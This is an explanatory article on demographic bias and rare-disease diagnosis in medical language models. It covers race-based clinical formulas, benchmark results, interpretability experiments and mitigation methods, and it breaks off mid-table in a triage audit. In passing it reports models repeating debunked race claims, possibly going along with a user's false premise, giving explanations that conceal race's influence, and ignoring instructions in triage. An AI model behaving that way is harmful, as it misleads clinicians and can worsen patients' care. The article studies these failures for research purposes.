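Some false claims about race in the training text were once part of standard medical practice. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. From 2009, many American laboratories used a formula that combined creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The usual justification was that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) call this claim false in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*.

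The race adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the formula estimates their kidney function at 18 before any adjustment. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once this estimate falls to 20. The White patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, which is too high. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. Race is a social category, and the adjustment could delay a Black patient's diagnosis or transplant.

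Lung tests had a similar problem. The software compares how much air a patient can breathe out with the normal amount for someone of the same age, sex and height. It traditionally set that normal amount 10–15% lower for Black patients. If the normal amount is 4.0 litres, a patient who breathes out 3.2 litres is at 80% of normal. Lowering the normal amount to 3.5 litres puts the same patient at 91%, so a doctor may overlook lung disease. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral interpretation in 2023.

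### The 2023 test of false beliefs

Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked the 45 replies from each model for debunked claims.

| Topic | What the models answered |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the race adjustment, even when the question did not mention race |
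| Lung function | Race-based answers appeared only when the question mentioned a Black patient |
| Skin thickness | All four models described differences that do not exist |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 correctly denied any difference in all five runs, while Claude sometimes gave a biological reason for one |
| Brain size | All four models correctly denied any difference |

The training text could explain why the kidney and lung answers differed. Race was a term in the kidney formula, so most older texts that state the formula include race, whereas a general description of lung capacity can omit it. The correct answers about brain size may be due more to post-training. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected some replies on sensitive topics where online misinformation is well known.

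Five runs are enough to find some faults but too few to estimate how common they are. If a model answers falsely 20% of the time, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one false answer, compared with 20% for a single run. GPT-4's five correct answers about pain are compatible with an error rate of up to about 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Some of the false replies may have come from a tendency to go along with the user, since the prompt "Tell me about skin thickness differences between Black and white skin" assumes that differences exist.

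*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) tested Gemini Pro and GPT-4 on the questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues had given to medical trainees. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. Each prompt included the age, sex and training year of a real trainee, so the models may partly have been predicting how such a trainee would answer.

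Neither model rated Black and White patients' pain significantly differently overall. When the analysis combined the models and the trainees, more false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients. However, the estimate of how GPT-4 differed from the trainees was too imprecise to show whether false beliefs affected GPT-4's own ratings.

Developers have since replaced all the models in both tests, so these results are a poor guide to current ones. Newer training text should contain more about the race-free kidney formula, but the older textbooks and papers remain available for training. A good repeat of the tests would use neutral wording and run each question dozens of times. It would also ask the model to apply the formula, for instance to set a drug dose for a Black patient, because a model might describe the 2021 change correctly and still calculate with the old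 multiplier.

### Do models know less about what they read less often?

False claims about race may persist in models because many texts repeat them, while too few texts may state the facts about rare diseases for models to learn them. Researchers have tested the explanation for rare diseases by comparing a model's accuracy with how often medical papers mention each fact.

In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) turned entries from SNOMED CT, a large database of medical terms, into questions such as "What is diabetes treated by?" They then counted the PubMed papers that mention both the subject and the answer of each question. In the test set, 81% of these subject-answer pairs appeared together in fewer than ten papers. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 22.86% less accurate on these rare pairs than on pairs that appeared together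 in at least 1,000 papers. The difference is relative, so an accuracy of 40% on the common pairs would mean about 31% on the rare ones. For Llama 2, a general model, the drop was 16.86%.

Frequency explains only part of the drop. Rare facts also more often belong to questions with several correct answers, which Yi and colleagues call one-to-many knowledge. For example, hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. If a test repeats the same question for each disease and accepts only that disease as the answer, a model that always answers "stroke" is marked correct on only one of the three items, although its answer is true every time.

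*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simpler true-or-false statements from a similar database. Average accuracy ranged from 41% for statements about signs and symptoms to 95% for those about proteins. Models tended to make more errors in categories whose terms are rarer in PubMed, but the pattern is loose and covers only ten categories, and some kinds of false statement are easier to reject than others. Three-quarters of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would score 75%. The Llama 3 models averaged 68% and the GPT models 83%.

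Retrieval, which gave the models relevant facts to read before answering, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, to 96.5%. This is close to a best case, because the facts came from the same collection that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. Doctors may ask questions about rare diseases whose answers are not in any such collection.

### A test on ultra-rare diseases

Knowing a fact about a disease is easier than recognising the disease in a patient. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) tested diagnosis on 2,000 patients from published reports. Each model received a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and named the five most likely diseases. The paper classed diseases as ultra-rare if they affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people.

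The team compared the models with two programs that are not language models. Exomiser, which clinicians use, ranks the genes that might explain a patient's findings. The team's own retrieval program compares the findings with stored profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases. It weights each matching finding by −ln f, where f is the share of diseases that have the finding. A finding shared by half of the diseases gets a weight of 0.7, and one found in 1% of them gets 4.6. The score does not depend on how common the disease is.

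| System | First guess correct, less rare diseases | First guess correct, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 (32 billion) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Retrieval program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

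Llama 3.1 was the best of eight small open models on ultra-rare diseases, and the worst was right only 0.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, did much better. The benefit of reasoning was smaller than it appears in the table, because the model returned no answer for some of the harder cases when reasoning was on. On the cases it completed in both modes, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

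A few well-known diseases exaggerate the drop. Neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours on nerves, accounts for over a third of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy falls to about 10% on less rare diseases and is 1.3% to 4.9% on ultra-rare ones. Their accuracy on less rare diseases is then roughly two to six times as high as on ultra-rare ones, instead of about nine to twenty-five times. The retrieval program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases barely changes, at 23.3%.

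A hospital that uses only a weak model's most confident answers may still get mostly wrong diagnoses. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed p/c, because selecting answers does not add correct ones. Llama 3.1 is right in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so if it answered only a tenth of them, at most 46% of its answers could be right, even if its confidence scores identified every case it had solved.

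The retrieval program's accuracy is uncertain. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the disease's profile drew on the same publication as the patient's record. When Jiang and colleagues removed findings that only this publication supported, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 25.6%. Removing every finding the publication supported lowered it to 5.2%, but this probably removes too much, since other publications support many of the same findings. The language models may also have had an advantage, if the published reports were in their training text.

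### Why exposure may not explain everything

If accuracy depended only on how much text a model had seen about a disease, models should be equally accurate on less rare and ultra-rare diseases with equal coverage. Jiang and colleagues could not measure coverage in the models' training text, so they used the number of patients with each disease in their own collection instead. Among diseases with the same number of patients, 95% of the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. The gap also remained when they paired diseases with similar numbers of patients, but this produced only 13 pairs.

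The number of patients in one collection is a weak measure of a model's exposure to a disease. Two diseases might each have ten recorded patients, while one also has thousands of web pages and a patient charity. The matching therefore casts doubt on a simple explanation based on exposure but does not refute it. RareArena, another benchmark that the team discusses, found that accuracy did not decline as diseases became rarer, but rose with the number of mentions in PubMed. Its patients came from published case reports, in which a very rare disease can be well represented.

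The retrieval program did almost as well on ultra-rare diseases as on less rare ones, using the same findings as the language models, which suggests that ultra-rare diseases are not inherently harder to recognise. About a quarter of them even have a finding recorded for no other disease, compared with 18% of the less rare ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the language models fail to use the evidence they are given. The comparison does not establish this, because the retrieval program can look up each disease's profile, while a language model has to rely on what it learned in training and could also fail because it never learned the profile.

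Giving language models the profiles would help separate these explanations. If their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases rose to match that on less rare ones, missing knowledge would be the likely cause of the gap. If the gap remained, the models would be having trouble using the knowledge or still favouring familiar diseases.

### Adding knowledge from outside the model

In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) simulated patients with 575 rare diseases, using an older medical expert system whose rules specialists had written by hand. A language model turned each case into a conversation between patient and doctor. GPT-4o then listed five possible diagnoses for each case, and the list included the right one 56.8% of the time.

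The team also trained a small model to suggest rare diseases and gave its suggestions to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's list then included the right disease 74.4% of the time, compared with 52.7% when GPT-4o produced the rare suggestions itself. Prompting GPT-4o to think of rare diseases therefore did not help, and the improvement must have come from the small model's additional knowledge. However, the test favoured the small model because the same expert system had produced both its training cases and the test cases.

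In DeepRare, a language model acts as an agent, using outside tools and medical sources to reach a diagnosis. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, describe its gains as modest and dependent on accurate extraction of the patient's findings. Jiang and colleagues write that developers of specialised and agentic systems have not reported results by disease rarity or removed overlap between the test cases and the systems' sources. A high overall score could therefore hide poor results on the rarest diseases.

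### Why case reports and hospital notes give different results

Doctors who write a case report already know the diagnosis, so they can select the findings that point to it. Hospital notes also record the patient's other problems. In MIMIC-RD, the set of hospital patients with rare diseases that billing codes can miss, software extracted an average of 128 findings for each of the 145 patients. Eiz AlDin and colleagues gave these lists to five open models and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, ranked the right disease first 20.3% of the time and in its top ten 40.1% of the time. The models did better when patients had the typical findings of their disease. The team did not test the leading commercial models.

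Yang and colleagues measured how irrelevant findings affect diagnosis in 4,306 patients with rare diseases from Chinese hospitals. In one group, each patient's notes contained more than four findings that match the standard description of the disease, but these made up only 14% of the findings that software extracted. Exomiser listed the right disease among its first five suggestions for 13.4% of these patients. When the team deleted every finding that did not match, the figure rose to 42.7%. A doctor can make that selection only after knowing the diagnosis, for example when writing a case report.

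Full notes also contain clues that a list of findings leaves out, such as scans, family history and the course of the illness. The team developed RareSeek-R1, a language model with 70 billion weights, further trained on about 149,000 texts about rare diseases, including almost 49,000 hospital records. RareSeek-R1's first guess was right for 68.4% of the 4,306 patients when it was given the full notes, and for 19.2% when it was given only the list of findings from those notes. MIMIC-RD's low scores may therefore be partly due to information missing from its lists.

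Some of these clues may come from doctors who already suspected the disease. Yang and colleagues list genetic findings and response to treatment among the useful details in the notes. A doctor who orders a specific genetic test has already done part of the diagnosis, so a model's success on completed records may overstate how much it would help at the start of the diagnostic process.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages of care for this reason. Its system combines the answers of several language models. At the first stage, the system received only the patient's history and the details available at a first visit. Later, it also received test results. The cases came from published reports and American hospital records.

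| Patients and information given | Best general model tested, first guess correct | Specialised system, first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-rare diseases, list of findings | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 22.4% | Retrieval program, 25.6% |
| MIMIC-RD, about 128 findings per patient | Llama 3.3, 20.3% | None tested |
| RareBench, selected findings | GPT-5, 35.3% | RareSeek-R1, 39.2% |
| Records from other Chinese hospitals, full notes | GPT-5, 57.8% | RareSeek-R1, 71.9% |
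| RareLens cases, first visit | GPT-5, 57.1% | RareLens, 65.5% |
| RareLens cases, after tests | GPT-5, 81.0% | RareLens, 88.4% |

Both GPT-5 and the specialised systems do far better with full notes or test results than with a list of findings. However, the rows cover different diseases, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the information alone. The within-patient comparison for RareSeek-R1 is better evidence that the information matters.

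These models could also suggest common diseases, except in MIMIC-RD, where the prompt asked only for rare ones. But every patient in the table had a rare disease, so suggesting rare diseases too readily would carry little penalty. The RareLens project also tested screening on a mixture of rare and common cases. Its screening model detected 77.8% of the patients with rare diseases and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. About 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease, but that share would be lower if rare diseases were less common than in the data, where 27% of patients had one.

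Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a rare disease. The model would correctly flag about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 62 of the other 950. Only 39% of the patients it flagged would have the disease. That may still be useful if the next step is a cheap blood test, but much less so if it is an invasive procedure.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, the company's diagnostic system, which works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. *Science* published the study in October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

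A South Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, explains that several simulated doctors propose diagnoses and debate them before MAI-DxO settles on one. Physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the 304 journal cases. The report also relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital.

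The comparison was still fairer than the one Microsoft published a year earlier. King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) that MAI-DxO had solved up to 85% of the journal cases. The 21 physicians in that test solved 19.9%, but they could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Physicians with references scored higher in the new study, which suggests that this ban accounted for some of the original gap.

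MAI-DxO's results show that systems built from language models need not perform poorly on hard diagnoses. They do not give an accuracy rate for ultra-rare diseases, since a hard journal case can be an unusual form of a common disease. Journal cases also have a known diagnosis and enough recorded evidence to reach it, which an ordinary patient's record may lack. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

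### Rare diseases in patients with thin records

A patient with a rare disease may be doubly disadvantaged if the medical system has recorded little about them. The clearest evidence concerns the amount of detail in the record, not race or sex. Jiang and colleagues used their retrieval program to flag the cases in which its first guess was most likely to be right. They measured confidence by the gap in score between the program's two top-ranked diseases, and that gap tends to grow with the number of recorded findings.

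The program flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two findings, but 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Yet its first guess was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. The program could help many patients with few findings, but its confidence rule would never draw a doctor's attention to them. Correcting for the number of findings would make the rule fairer but would lower the accuracy of the flagged cases from 81.0% to 70.7%.

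Jiang and colleagues expect the rule to exclude patients at their first appointment, patients who see generalists, and those in health systems that do not routinely record detailed findings. If doctors investigate some racial or income groups less thoroughly, the rule would exclude more of those patients. To test this, researchers could compare how well the model recognises the same rare disease in patients from different groups, first using their records as they are and then using the same number of findings for each patient. A gap that disappeared in the second comparison would point to unequal record-keeping, while one that remained would suggest the model recognises the disease less well in some groups.

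## Tracing and changing the bias inside a model

Researchers can change the numbers inside an open model while it runs and see whether its answers change. They have used this method to switch the sex of invented patients almost at will, and to partly change their race. Only one study has tried removing race information while models read real hospital notes, and doing so barely affected the answers. Instructions and retraining have narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others.

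### Why change a model's internal state

Counts of groups and diseases in a corpus can't show what a model learned from them. A paired-case test can show that a word such as "woman" changed the answer, but not how. It also can't explain why a model makes the sarcoidosis patients it invents female, because the prompt contains no word for the patient's sex that the test could change.

Researchers can look inside a model by training a probe, a simple program that predicts something, such as the patient's sex, from the model's internal numbers. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, stress that a successful probe shows only a correlation. A model may hold information about a patient's sex that has no influence on its answer, so researchers have to change the numbers to find out whether it does.

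A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching, the method that Mo and colleagues used on drug-name endings, can also test where a model holds a patient's sex:

1. Run the model on "The patient is Male" and save the activations for the word "Male".
2. Run it on a request for a patient with sarcoidosis, and record the probability that it describes a man.
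3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.
4. See how much the probability changed, then try other layers and tokens.

If the probability of "Male" rises from p to p*, the rewrite score is (p* − p)/(1 − p). A rise from 2% to 51% scores 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible increase.

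A patch might also change the answer just by disrupting the model. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which examines how a model predicts different groups' survey answers, includes controls for this. Some control patches use activations from unrelated groups, and others use the correct activation values in a shuffled order. A patch that carries information about a group should have more effect than either control.

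### Where one model holds sex and race

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open general model with 7 billion weights. They first used the prompts from the original GPT-4 test to generate 1,000 patients per disease. Women made up 98% of OLMo's sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in the United States.

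Patching had the most effect in a middle layer, layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. At normal strength, the "Male" activations did not change the sex of the generated patients. Doubling them made every generated patient with either disease male, and the text remained fluent.

Doubled activations may be unlike any state the model reaches by itself, so they show that this location can control the patient's sex, but not that it normally does. A test in the other direction is more convincing because it used no scaling. The team copied activations from pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into a request for a patient with colon cancer, and the share of women rose from 8% to 96%. The name of a disease can therefore carry information about sex even when the prompt doesn't state the patient's sex. This information isn't specific to medicine, because activations from "prostate"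 also removed the female pronouns from 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers.

Race was harder to change. OLMo made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with real shares of about 38% and 21%. Patches affected race both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. Changing a single layer had less effect on race than on sex, even with scaling. Changing up to 11 neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests the model spreads information about race more widely.

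Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether the same method affects clinical predictions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their sex, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. A "female" patch produced 3.5 percentage points more "yes" answers than a "male" one, and a "Black" patch produced 8.25 points more than a "White" one. Stating the patient's sex or race in words instead gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. The racial gap varied widely with the wording of the question, so the larger figure for patching may not be meaningful. Women have higher rates of depression, and the experiment cannot distinguish reasonable use of that fact from stereotyping.

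Patching also slightly changed where OLMo ranked the correct diagnosis. The average rank differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from 500 answers about a single case, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, also found that models spread information about race over many internal units. Three open models guessed patients' race from sentences in hospital notes that mentioned only clues such as language or country. Llama 3.1 guessed "Asian" for 395 of 537 White patients. When the team reversed the effect of neurons linked to explicit racial words, about 80% of the targeted wrong guesses became correct. Neurons linked to countries and languages had less influence, even though they were more active in Llama, so a neuron's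 activity is a poor guide to its effect. The experiment shows little about care because Hu and colleagues did not test the models' medical advice, which may stay the same even if a model stops writing "Asian".

### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to interpret because a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what each latent represents by inspecting the text that activates it. They can then strengthen the latent or set it to zero, and convert the result back into activations.

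Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models. They looked for the latents that best predicted whether a discharge summary described a Black or a White patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries stated race. In both models, the most predictive latent responded strongly to "African-American" and also responded to cocaine use. In the smaller model, the text that activated this latent most strongly also included mentions of gunshot wounds and incarceration.

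The team strengthened this latent while the models judged whether 500 hospital patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a latent for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, so a clinician could not have discovered the cause by reading them.

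These increases do not measure how biased the models normally are. The team chose how much to strengthen the latent partly because that setting produced many "yes" answers. The latent also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it may have added those ideas directly. The experiment shows that the models link race with violence internally, but a paired-case test better measures how much a patient's race changes the answer.

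Setting the latent to zero made the models invent fewer Black patients, and worked better than an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition and model | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, smaller model | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, smaller model | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, larger model | 99% | 84% | 73% |

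The remedy did not carry over to clinical questions. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether real patients' notes suggested each of these conditions, and whether the invented patients in the Q-Pain cases should receive pain medication. Stating that a patient was Black instead of White changed the balance between "yes" and "no" in all five tests. The largest gap, for fibroids, corresponded to about 1.7 times the odds of a "yes". On the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one White patients.

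Setting every race-related latent to zero changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests, but in the cocaine test it pushed the answers too far towards "yes" for White patients. The models may mix race with medical concepts when they process a full note, so removing a few racial latents leaves most of race's influence in place. Removing the medical concepts as well could make the answers less accurate.

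### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction can reduce a gap without removing the association behind it, and it may cause new errors. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) measured both effects in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The model read discharge summaries and decided whether each patient had any of 16 diseases, first with the patient described as one sex and then as the other. Its answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. The summaries stayed the same, so they would often have contradicted one of the two descriptions, which may have inflated these rates.

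| Change to the model or prompt | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

Both instructions made more correct answers wrong than they fixed, because the model had answered most questions correctly without them. The drop in accuracy with step-by-step reasoning may partly come from replies in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

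Trajectory-guided steering, the team's own method, measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at successive layers. If the preference grows, the method strengthens it. If a "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes against it. If early and late layers disagree, the method leaves the answer unchanged. The method also raised accuracy in two other models and on three other datasets. However, the share of answers that changed with the patient's sex fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%.

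The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) tested prompts on difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. An instruction to avoid bias lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. Adding step-by-step reasoning instead raised accuracy by 1.7 points for men and lowered it by 0.5 for women, compared with the original prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy changed by less than half a point with the instruction alone.

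Another option is to have the model retrieve medical sources, which Xing and Gouliev suggest may reduce some explicit racial bias when it ranks diagnoses.

### Fine-tuning on balanced cases

Benkirane and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 *JAMA* examples, balanced by gender and ethnicity. They then compared its accuracy on labelled and unlabelled cases of the same kind.

| Patient label | Accuracy gap before, in points | Accuracy gap after, in points |
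|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 points, but the gap between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results widened from about 6 to 8 points. Chance may explain some of these small changes. In a separate version trained to write explanations, the wording for female patients shifted from leaning feminine to leaning slightly masculine. Outside medicine, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) likewise warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

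Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the balanced labels were responsible. The comparison was with the original GPT-4o mini, so any effect could also have come from the additional training on *JAMA* cases. Comparing the model with a second copy, fine-tuned on the same cases with unbalanced labels, would separate the two explanations.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant details

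In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) used preference training. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answered a medical question that did not mention the patient's identity. The model in training then gave two answers to the same question with a random race or gender added. Training favoured whichever answer was closer in meaning to the teacher's. The team used about 1,500 questions and first removed those in which the patient's identity should matter.

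One study tested four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on pain treatment, referrals and scans, and triage judgements. Before training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions. Training reduced the gaps in all four models on the pain and treatment questions. In triage, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research did not fall much.

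This is the best evidence here that a remedy can work beyond its training examples, because the test cases came from other datasets. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the bias. The preferred answer was not necessarily the fairer one, and the method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher. The models may have kept the underlying associations and learned only to answer consistently when a prompt mentions race or gender. Tests with invented patients, or with notes that only hint at race, could show whether the associations remain.

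EquityGuard, the method in Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, uses contrastive training, which pulls some internal representations together and pushes others apart. It compares three versions of a question: one without social details, one with a single detail such as "African-American", and one with another detail added, such as "low-income". If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the first version to the second and third, the extra training loss is

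max(0, 1 + d₁ − d₂)

Reducing this loss moves the version with one social detail closer to the neutral question and the version with two details further from it. Yet when all three describe the same medical problem, they should usually receive the same answer. The method could therefore make a model ignore one social detail but respond more strongly to a combination of details.

The preprint's results were uneven. The next table shows how well two models ranked suitable clinical trials for patients, on a scale where 100% is a perfect ranking.

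| Label added to the patient | Llama 3, standard | Llama 3, EquityGuard | Mistral, standard | Mistral, EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 72.6% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Native American | 67.7% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| Low income | 81.3% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| Disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% | 50.4% | 56.9% |

Racial gaps narrowed, partly because scores for Asian patients fell. But Llama 3 became much worse at finding trials for disabled patients, and Mistral did for low-income patients. The datasets contain only 183 patients in total, so some of these swings may be noise. On medical exam questions without added labels, Llama 3's error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.3%, so anyone who checked only that task would have missed the problem.

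### The missing training experiment

None of these experiments shows whether the demographic balance of a corpus causes a model's bias. Patching locates an association after training has created it, and a remedy can suppress a bias whatever caused it. A direct test would be to train the same medical model twice, changing only the demographic balance of the patients in the corpus.

Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of the patient mix in the training text. Maslenkova and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different corpora, but the corpora differed in much more than the patients they described. Benkirane and colleagues changed the balance of patients, but only in fine-tuning, and they had no unbalanced copy for comparison.

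Researchers could make three versions of one corpus, in which 40%, 60% and 80% of the sarcoidosis patients with a stated race are Black. They would change only racial labels, and only where the rest of the passage still made sense. They would then train several small models on each version, using different random seeds to measure how much models vary by chance.

If the models' invented patients were also 40%, 60% and 80% Black, the models would be reproducing the proportions in the text. Shares such as 30%, 70% and 95% would indicate amplification, and three similar shares would suggest that the bias comes from indirect associations or other parts of the corpus. Repeating the test after giving every model the same post-training would show how much that stage adds. Paired pain cases could then show whether changing who appears in the text also changes the treatment a model recommends.

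## Whether larger and newer models are less biased

Larger and newer language models generally have more medical knowledge, but they are not consistently less biased. Some gaps between patient groups shrink from one model to the next, while others grow. In the largest comparison of open models for triage, the most stable was a small model fine-tuned for that task.

### Four changes that people call scaling

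"Scaling" can mean adding weights, releasing a new generation, training further on medical text, or letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A fair test changes one of these and keeps the other three fixed, but few studies do this.

| Change | Example of a comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| More weights | GPT-2 in four sizes | Design and training text |
| Newer generation | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Only the test cases |
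| Medical training | A Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on triage | The starting weights |
| Longer reasoning | One model with reasoning on and off | The weights and the test cases |

A new generation of models usually differs from the previous one in size, training text and post-training. If the new models are less biased, comparing the two generations cannot show which of these changes helped.

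### Ten open models triage the same children

In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues published an audit of ten open models that assigned children in an emergency department an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The main test used 352 real visits with detailed notes. Each model rated the case alone, then rated it again with one extra line, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured". The lines covered 18 details:

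- race or ethnicity, and language
- insurance, neighbourhood income, neighbourhood deprivation and housing
- earlier emergency visits, recent hospital stays, earlier discharges and access to a regular doctor
- health literacy, mental health, substance use, safety at home, rural or urban location, means of arrival, time of arrival and crowding in the department.

The prompt instructed the models to judge only the child's clinical condition, and it listed all of these details except the means of arrival as invalid reasons to change the level. The audit therefore tested instruction-following as well as bias.

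Aljohani and colleagues counted a shift whenever the extra line changed the level. They counted shifts towards less urgency, which can delay care, separately from shifts towards more urgency, and also counted shifts of more than one level. The next table covers only the first two groups in the list because some details, such as a warning from an ambulance crew, can be medically relevant.

| Model | Weights | Shifts after race or language | Shifts after insurance, area or housing | Shifts of more than one level after race or language |
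|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on triage | 7 billion | 4.6% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 19.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 14 billion | 22.8% | 25.8% | 3.0% |
| MedLLaMA2 | 7 billion | 10.5% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma | 4 billion | 12.6% | 20.3% | 0% |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 40.5% | 41.0% | 29.7% |
| MedGemma, text only | 27 billion | 71.7% | 70.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 57.7% | 58.6% | 31.2% |
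| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 52.8% | 56.8% | 19.7% |

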